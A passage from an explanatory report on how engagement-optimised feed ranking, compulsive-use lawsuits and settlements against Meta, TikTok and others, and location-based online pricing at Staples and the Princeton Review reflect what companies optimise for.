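- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the most extreme users

The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the reverse-chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3 per cent rise in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent probably refers to outrage. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement-based feed was an imitation, but the result is consistent with those from Twitter and X.

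The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight presents this as a by-product of showing less from the loudest accounts, regardless of what they wrote. Northwestern University, however, says the feed was also less likely to show toxic posts and more likely to show constructive ones. If so, the reduction was partly built into the design, which makes it less impressive.

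### Whether people want what they click on

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they had read. Overall, participants rated tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly higher than those in the reverse-chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so the ranking that kept people on the site longer also showed them political tweets they said they wanted less. The small positive result for tweets overall suggests that clicks aren't always a bad guide to what people want.

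For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to design a feed for an invented person, the participants chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than an engagement-maximising feed. However, people may find it easier to choose reliable sources for someone else than for themselves. The researchers also excluded people who showed no gap between the news they said they wanted and the posts they engaged with, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common that gap is.

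A larger study asked about people's values instead of individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach X's algorithmic feed, "For You". They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the feed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were the same, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

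The values in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that X's ranking favoured, the correlation was −0.15. The second correlation is statistically clear but weak, so it may be fairer to describe the ranking as largely unrelated to users' values than as opposed to them. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

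Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the engagement recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Facebook also gave comments a high weight.

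The explanation is plausible, but the analysis of users' own behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies, and nobody has yet tested the mechanism with an experiment. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the evidence when it attributes the mismatch to users being more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which may be true of replies but is not true of likes or reposts.

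### Ranking by what people say they want

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then keeping the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter had chosen.

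But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side. A feed like this could become an echo chamber, where people hear mainly from those who agree with them. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how readers felt about the two political sides afterwards.

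The problem may arise partly because there were so few tweets to choose from. About half of the twenty came from the engagement-based ranking, and the set may have included hardly any polite tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. The tendency to favour that side may also be specific to politics. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion, instead found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own group.

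Another approach is to let users set the weights. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built controls for the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. A user who cares about nature and is tired of status can turn nature up and status down. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses, and the program combines these labels with the user's weights to score the post. The arithmetic is much like Facebook's, except that the user chooses the weights and they apply to values instead of predicted clicks.

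The new order of posts was almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation was 0.06, which means the two rankings would agree on the order of two randomly chosen posts about 53 per cent of the time. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also asked participants which of two feeds, one of them X's own, reflected their values. People could tell the feeds apart, but found it harder when the feed combined more values.

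People's ability to recognise a feed shows that the controls have a noticeable effect, but not that anybody would be happier after a month of using them. A person who asks for less conflict may also be asking for less disagreement. Epstein acknowledges that feeds ranked by users' own values could do little more than echo their tastes, according to Stanford University.

### How a feed makes people feel

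Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's ranking to choose tweets that made people happier and less angry, reasoning that happy users would be more likely to return. Readers felt happier after reading the tweets it chose, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, by 0.27, and slightly sadder and more anxious. The tweets also worsened readers' view of their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations and slightly improved their view of their own side. Readers reported these reactions to single tweets immediately, when a researcher asked about them.

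Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues got better evidence by changing people's X feeds as they used them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), they used a browser extension that reordered the feed in about three seconds. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group of users and inserted extra ones for another, while two control groups kept their normal feeds.

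The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were changed for the last seven days, and they reported how they felt in small surveys within the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger was about 5 points lower with fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher with more. Sadness moved in the same directions by about 4 points. Most participants (74 per cent) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

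When Piccardi and colleagues asked people afterwards about their emotions over the previous week, the differences were no longer significant. Either the anger passed quickly or people don't remember their moods very well. Longer experiments also found little effect on how people felt in general. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, detected no change in life satisfaction after seven weeks. A feed can probably make someone angry for a moment, but these experiments don't provide good evidence that ranking makes people less happy with their lives.

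A feed can also affect how people think others feel. Northwestern University reports that Bluesky users of the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. They also became less accurate at judging how acceptable other users found toxic posts. This is worrying because people may behave differently if they think everyone around them is furious.

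In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. But in four earlier studies with 7,295 people, described in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, an engagement-based ranking led people to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to write such posts themselves. Those studies used a simulated social network, and people may intend to post without doing so. The Bluesky experiment is the better test because it used a real feed, although eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

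### Whether ranking changes attitudes

The best-known evidence against a lasting effect comes from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 American election campaign, academics working with Meta, which owns both, moved some users from the normal feed to a reverse-chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the switch changed how much political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes over periods of up to three months. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either. The reshare result is striking because Facebook's staff had considered reshares one of the main ways bad political content spread.

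Other researchers accept these findings but disagree about what they mean. Milli and colleagues point out that an experiment on some of a platform's users can't detect how ranking changes what everyone else posts. If political parties write nastier posts because the formula rewards them, as parties in Poland and Spain told Facebook they did, people on a reverse-chronological feed will see nastier posts too. Gauthier and colleagues mention worries about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation, and warn more generally that a company can change its algorithm during an experiment without the researchers knowing. They also suggest that party loyalty and hostility are slow to change.

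The researchers found a further possible explanation in their own experiment. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the reverse-chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the reverse-chronological feed, so the researchers could compare switching the algorithm on with switching it off.

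Switching the algorithmic feed off did not change political attitudes, as on Facebook. Switching it on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the reverse-chronological feed. People who switched it on also started following more conservative activists. If they keep following those accounts, switching the algorithm off won't undo its effects.

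This explanation is clever, but it is still an inference, because the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. X's default was the algorithmic feed, so the users who had been on the reverse-chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have differed from the others in ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure. Neither switch affected polarisation between the parties, which was one of the main outcomes in the 2020 experiments.

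More targeted changes have had some effect on polarisation. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margin of error is wide, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. The two effects were about the same size, which is odd because exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in one group and rose by only 23 per cent in the other. The researchers asked the question the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted a month.

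A much larger experiment followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of users on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The lead researcher is the same Jonathan Stray whose 2020 essay called for better metrics. He and his colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, took three of the entries and added two of their own:

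- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing them with political posts that both sides would find valuable
- adding news on the user's favourite topics from 95 credible sources

The analysis covered 9,386 people, including a control group. Together, the five new feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a shift of about one percentile for someone in the middle of a bell curve. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party.

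| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm switched off | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
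| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five new rankings | Up to six months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

The broad changes had no measurable effect on polarisation, while the two that selected posts for their tone or content had small effects. This makes sense if polarisation depends mainly on hostile posts, because a reverse-chronological feed still contains many of them and differs from an algorithmic feed in many other ways.

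The result from Stray and colleagues is fragile, however. Only three of the ten main outcomes they had named in advance changed significantly. The other seven included well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for political violence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Only two of the five feeds significantly affected polarisation by themselves: the one that demoted outrage as well as promoting constructive posts, and the one that added news.

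Stray and colleagues argue that the effect would be larger if a platform made such a change for everyone, because their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it couldn't change what politicians and journalists choose to post. Their argument is reasonable but untested. They also call the changes sustainable, because a platform could keep a new ranking running indefinitely. But the experiment didn't test whether attitudes would stay changed after people stopped using the new feeds, because participants were still using them when they answered the final questions.

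### What the alternatives cost

If a less divisive feed drives people away, a company that sells advertising has a strong reason to avoid it. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a smaller change, moving hostile posts down the feed, had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though the study was too small to rule out a modest drop.

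The five feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased active use of X by 19 seconds. The increase suggests that X's own ranking may not have maximised time spent, because predicted replies and likes are only proxies for time spent, which is itself a proxy for benefit.

The effect on users' experience was also mixed. On Bluesky, people with the diversified feed said after the election that they enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement-based feed did, according to Northwestern University. In the larger experiment, the new feeds slightly worsened users' reported experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop was largest, at 0.068, for the feed that added news, which was also one of the two that slightly reduced polarisation. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that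 negative news is unpleasant to read and may have displaced posts that people valued.

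## Compulsive use by young people: the evidence and the lawsuits

A teenager who is still scrolling at one in the morning, wishing they had stopped at eleven, adds as much to a platform's time spent as one who is enjoying it. Thousands of families and school districts, nearly every American state and the European Union have accused the largest platforms of designing their apps to encourage compulsive use. The companies deny it. Experiments provide good evidence that adults use these apps more than they would like. The evidence of harm to the average teenager is weaker, and most of the test cases so far have ended in settlements, which don't resolve the question.

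### How the features raise time spent

The time somebody spends on an app each day is the number of visits, multiplied by the items viewed per visit and the time spent on each item. Four features come up repeatedly in the cases:

- Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, so there is never an obvious place to stop.
- Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it. Doing nothing used to mean stopping, and now it means watching more.
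- Push notifications appear on the phone when the app is closed, and bring people back for visits they hadn't planned.
- Personalised recommendation picks whatever this particular user is most likely to watch or respond to, so each item is more likely to hold their attention.

Suppose a girl opens an app eight times a day and watches ten 30-second videos each time, which takes 40 minutes. If notifications bring her back two more times a day and better recommendations keep her for twelve videos instead of ten, the total rises to 60 minutes. Videos that are more worthwhile could have the same effect, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

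Companies have set targets for the time users spend on their products, such as YouTube's goal of a billion hours a day. Reuters reported that jurors in Los Angeles this year saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. He testified that Meta had since changed its approach.

Some of TikTok's internal figures became public in October 2024, when NPR read passages that Kentucky's attorney general had failed to black out properly in a lawsuit. TikTok had calculated that a user was likely to form a habit after 260 videos. At eight seconds each, that takes about 35 minutes. The company had also tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after a set time, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One of the company's measures of the tool's success was whether media coverage improved public trust in TikTok.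 Kentucky was suing the company and chose which passages to quote, but the tool barely reduced teenagers' use, whatever its purpose.

### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people have trouble controlling their own app use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over about twelve weeks in 2020. They offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave a random group an app for setting their own daily limits, but didn't pay them to use it.

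The paid group used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the offer lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The continued reduction suggests that part of the earlier use was habit. People who could set limits reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. This result is more informative, because someone with perfect self-control would not need a limit.

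Allcott and his colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. For a person who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes. This estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the 22-minute figure does. The participants were adult volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, so the percentage may not apply to 14-year-olds. The economists used "addiction" to mean habit combined with poor self-control, a definition much easier to meet than the criteria for a medical diagnosis.

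People can also use an app more than they would like because their peers use it, even if they have no trouble with self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked first about leaving alone, then about leaving if other students at their college did too. Some of the choices could be carried out with real money, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

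| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

Much of the $59 that a student wants for giving up TikTok compensates for being the only one who has missed what everybody else is talking about. If everyone left, nobody would miss out in this way, and the average user would pay for that to happen. The usual way of valuing a free product is to ask what people would accept to give it up, and this method would count TikTok as a large benefit to these students.

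The second question was harder to answer than the first, because few people have lived at a college without Instagram, and some students may have liked the idea more than they would like the reality. Still, the two experiments point to different remedies. A limit on their own phone can help a person who lacks self-control, but it makes things worse for someone in a collective trap unless their friends have one too.

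### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Commission issued the first official finding against these features on 6 February 2026, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names all four features. It says that TikTok constantly rewards users with new content, which shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", and that research links this to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control.

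Much of the case is about what TikTok measured. The European Commission said that in its risk assessment, TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to turn off infinite scroll after a while, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system.

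A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. But the findings are preliminary rather than a final ruling, and the company can still see the file and reply.

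### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who said the companies had hooked her as a child and she had developed anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Duffy reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury deliberated for more than eight days after a seven-week trial. The jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused substantial harm. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube.

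The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes $4.2 million of the total and YouTube's owner, Google, owes $1.8 million. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, the Cyprus Mail reports.

In its defence, Meta argued that Kaley's difficult childhood had caused her problems. YouTube said that it was a streaming service, not a social media site, and that her account showed only short periods of daily use. Her lawyer replied that she had often watched without logging in. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that use could be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive". Cristos Goodrow, who had made the case for watch time at YouTube, said that his children used the service for hours a day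 and that he thought it was good for them.

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, using evidence about one person. This jury heard far more about Kaley than any survey could collect, including her history before she became a heavy user, and it rejected the argument that her childhood explained everything. That is a reason to take the verdict seriously as a judgment about her. But the verdict doesn't show how many other users the same features have harmed, and a lawyer choosing a first test case has good reason to pick a severe one.

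The case also depended on separating the apps' design from their content. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, explains that the states suing Meta therefore planned to argue about how the apps worked and what the company knew, rather than about the posts. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that this relabels editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects.

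He has a point about recommendation, because choosing which posts to show is hard to separate from what the posts contain. Infinite scroll, too, would not hook people if the posts bored them. The objection is weaker for notifications sent at two in the morning or for autoplay, which works the same way whatever the next video is about.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Psychologists disagree about whether compulsive use should be diagnosed as an addiction. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted by Techdirt, describes both positions. Some researchers think compulsive use has enough in common with other addictions, including loss of control, symptoms resembling withdrawal and continued use despite harm, to justify a diagnosis. Others reply that the studies rely on self-reports, that the findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users have no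 real impairment unless they already had problems.

Nesi thinks the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop even though their use is seriously damaging their lives, but not the vast majority. Masnick uses her view against the lawsuits, but Nesi says that keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable, because a claim about a specific group is easier to defend than one about everyone with a phone.

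The dispute over population studies is similar. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). They found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues analysed the same kind of data and found a stronger link for social media alone, especially for girls. They argued that the earlier analysis had weakened the link by including television and other screen use.

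Neither analysis can show cause and effect, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more. An experiment can, but the best-known one involved adults. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement.

A small average effect can occur alongside serious harm to some people. Suppose that 5 teenagers in every 100 lose a full standard deviation of well-being and the other 95 are unaffected. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, which would be hard to detect in many surveys. In a country with 20 million teenagers, a million would be much worse off. Population studies are therefore evidence against the claim that social media badly harms most young people, but they give a court little information about one plaintiff.

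These studies could also miss the kind of harm that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. If Instagram makes life worse for a whole school, including the pupils who don't use it, comparing its heavy users with its light users won't show the damage.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled the morning after testimony ended. On the last day of testimony, lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide he had co-written about dealing with regulators. The slide, which he said he didn't remember writing, read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

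Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, on 26 August. It gives Meta six months to change its products, PPC Land (2026) reports. The main terms for users under 18 appear in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

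| Feature | New terms | Applies automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | Yes, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6:00 | Yes, unless a parent lifts it |
| Notifications | Muted during school hours and from 22:00 to 7:00 | Yes |
| Like counts | Hidden | Yes |
| Personalised feed | Teenagers can switch to one without recommendations | No, but a parent can require it |
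| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off | No, but a parent can require it |

Private messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the terms last ten years. According to the California Attorney General, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 22:00 to 7:00 if other platforms accept similar terms. The states had been expected to ask for an end to infinite scroll, but neither summary of the deal mentions this.

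The settlement restricts how long teenagers can use the apps and mostly leaves alone the formula that ranks what they see. In effect, Meta can still do this:

maximise predicted engagement

subject to: time per teenager ≤ 120 minutes a day

Under the two-hour limit, Meta no longer benefits from a third hour of scrolling, so it has less reason to make the apps hard to put down. But it still gains if a teenager who would have spent 50 minutes spends the full 120. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, made a similar objection in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026). He compared the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, and wanted Meta to deal with the recommendations themselves.

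But a limit that covers nearly all American teenagers has an advantage over the screen-time tools each of them could already use, because a student who loses Instagram at midnight misses little if the whole class loses it too. This only works if the class doesn't move to TikTok. Meta says this is why it wants its competitors to join, though it would also benefit commercially if they did.

Reports of the settlement's value range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The California Attorney General says up to $17 billion, PPC Land's total from the judgment's exhibits is at most $17.2 billion, and Meta says about $18 billion. PBS notes that Meta's figure apparently includes a large award for Texas. This is consistent with California's list of 51 participating attorneys general, which omits Texas, and Meta's count of 52. The gap between the two lower figures may depend on which smaller payments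 each one includes.

These are all maximum figures. According to Meta, $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and on each paying a matching amount. The remaining $12.7 billion is about $1.3 billion a year for ten years.

Meta denied liability, and the judge never ruled on the claims. The size of the payment is also weak evidence that Meta expected the claims to succeed. Bansal reports that Meta had said it could face damages of up to $1.4 trillion. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $14 billion, so a company might pay about as much as Meta did while believing it would almost certainly win.

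### The November trial and New Mexico

The next case that could reach a verdict was due for trial in Los Angeles in November. Two teenagers were suing Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and blamed compulsive habits on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Snap planned to argue that Snapchat was mainly a messaging service, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). That argument would have tested whether a jury treats an app built around friends' messages differently from one built around recommended videos.

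Meta settled with the first teenager, then with the second on 30 October. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Sources close to Meta said it settled for business reasons. Settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

The Los Angeles verdict is still the only one on an individual's claim of compulsive use. Courts use test cases, known as bellwethers, to learn what thousands of similar claims might be worth, but they can't learn much about what juries think if nearly every case settles first. For example, a Kentucky school district, chosen as the first of more than 1,000 to go to trial, settled for $27 million.

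Courts in New Mexico have also issued two large judgments against Meta, but neither sum measures harm from compulsive design. In the first case, a jury and a judge ordered Meta to pay about $942 million for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. In the second, a judge imposed $25 billion in penalties in October after a jury found that Meta had misled people about data privacy. Meta says it will appeal both, according to the Cyprus Mail. The child-safety ruling did, however, limit minors to 90 hours of use a month, Stocktonia reports. That is about three hours a day, a looser limit than the one in the August settlement.

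### Europe's next step

The European investigations are slower but examine the ranking itself more closely. In July 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against the design of Facebook and Instagram as well. Eunews (2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked in September about Meta's American deal, said the EU would not accept an agreement with "just one or two safety measures" and had received no offer good enough to close the cases.

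On 6 November the Commission added preliminary findings about TikTok's "For You" feed. It said that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more the algorithm recommends it, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It also found that pressing "not interested" might not be enough to change the feed. According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the suggested remedies include relying more on what users say they want and no longer using viewing time to choose recommendations.

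Of the measures in these cases, this one comes closest to changing the objective function. It would stop the feed from treating a video that somebody couldn't look away from as one they wanted. It might not protect the most vulnerable users, because a girl with an eating disorder may press "like" on videos that make it worse. TikTok can contest the findings, and the Commission has not yet made a final decision on any of these designs.

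The Commission is also planning a consumer-protection law, the Digital Fairness Act. Its public consultation in 2025 covered addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. Under the DSA, the Commission has to investigate each large platform and show that it managed its risks badly. In Meta's case, it took more than two years to reach even preliminary findings. A consumer law could set rules for particular features in advance and apply them to games and smaller apps too. Such rules would be easier to enforce, but a company that kept its target for time spent would still have a reason to look for features the law didn't name.

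## Online prices set by where customers live

A shop that maximises profit benefits from customers who can't easily buy elsewhere, because it can charge them more, just as a platform that maximises time spent benefits from users who find it hard to leave. Stray thought this could lead to poorer people paying more for the same product. This apparently happened at the office-supplies chain Staples, but in another well-known case the higher prices were mostly in richer areas.

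### The markup rule

Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. For a single shop, it depends heavily on what alternatives its customers have. Someone who lives near a rival shop will go there if the price rises, while someone an hour's drive from the nearest rival may pay the higher price.

The seller's objective function is:

profit = (price − cost) × units sold

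where cost means the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose this is $10 and the price is $15. Raising the price by 1 per cent, or 15 cents, adds 3 per cent to the $5 that the seller makes on each sale. If the elasticity is 3, the seller also loses 3 per cent of its sales, so the two effects cancel out and it has no reason to change the price. If the elasticity is 2, it loses only 2 per cent of its sales and should keep raising the price until it reaches $20. At that point another 1 per cent, or 20 cents, adds only 2 per cent to a $10 margin.

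In general, a 1 per cent rise adds price ÷ (price − cost) per cent to the margin. Setting this equal to the elasticity *e* and solving for the price gives the markup rule:

price = cost × *e* / (*e* − 1)

The rule works only if *e* is greater than 1. If *e* were lower, every price rise would lose so few customers that the seller would gain by raising the price again. In practice these gains eventually stop, because elasticity usually increases as a product gets more expensive.

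The formula doesn't include income, and the seller needs to know only where the rival's shops are, but poorer customers can still end up paying more. Suppose that *e* is 3 for people who live near a rival and 2 for people who don't, so that they pay $15 and $20 respectively. If 60 per cent of poorer households and 20 per cent of better-off ones live far from a rival, and every household buys one item, poorer households pay $18 on average and better-off ones pay $16.

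### Staples and the distance to a rival's shop

In December 2012, the Wall Street Journal reported that Staples' website showed different prices to people in different places. In an example from WORLD's *Only deal in town*, a black Swingline stapler might cost one person $15.79 and someone a few towns away $14.29.

The reporters built their own software to find out what affected the price. They tested every American postcode (ZIP code) 20 times and recorded how often each one got the discount, according to Consumerist's *Staples.com & Others Charge You Different Prices Based On Where You Live* (2012). They had to repeat the test because the price could vary within a postcode. The Consumerist writer's postcode in Philadelphia got the lower price 85 per cent of the time, while his old one in Brooklyn, where he had lived opposite an Office Depot, always got it.

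Staples's online prices varied for about a third of more than 1,000 randomly chosen products, and the discounted prices were 8 per cent lower on average, according to Palisades Hudson, a financial-planning firm. Staples seemed to offer discounts to customers within 20 miles of a rival such as OfficeMax or Office Depot, and VentureBeat reported that this was the biggest single factor in the price differences. In postcodes with a Staples shop but no competitor nearby, the website showed the higher price 86 per cent of the time (BGR, 2012).

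A small difference in elasticity would be enough to produce these prices. If the stapler cost Staples a hypothetical $10, the markup rule would give a price of $14.29 at an elasticity of 3.33 and $15.79 at 2.73.

Staples confirmed that its prices varied by location but did not explain its formula in detail. According to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, the companies investigated said they were doing online what physical shops already did, and that the differences reflected local business costs. Competition is the simpler explanation, because it would be odd for costs to follow the location of a rival's shops so closely. Costs may well explain part of the pattern, though, since places with several office-supply shops are probably cheaper to deliver to.

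ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports that people in lower-income postcodes saw the higher prices, and describes this as an inadvertent effect of the formula. Chains presumably open shops where they expect people to spend money, so a discount for living near a shop will tend to go to richer people. This gives Stray's claim some support, but the reporters inferred the rule from outside the company, and they compared the incomes of areas, not of the people who bought staplers.

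### The Princeton Review's regional prices

The Princeton Review sells tutoring for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Some Harvard students looking for price discrimination noticed that its website asked customers for their postcode before quoting a price. Vafa, Haigh and colleagues (2015), in *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, found that the cheapest package cost $2,760 in 74 per cent of postcodes, $3,000 in 18 per cent and $3,240 in the rest.

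ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, improved the students' software and collected the prices again in the summer of 2015. The most expensive package, Premier, cost from $6,600 to $8,400. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, ProPublica's reporters Larson, Mattu and Angwin matched these prices to census data for 26,892 postcode areas. They found that Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices.

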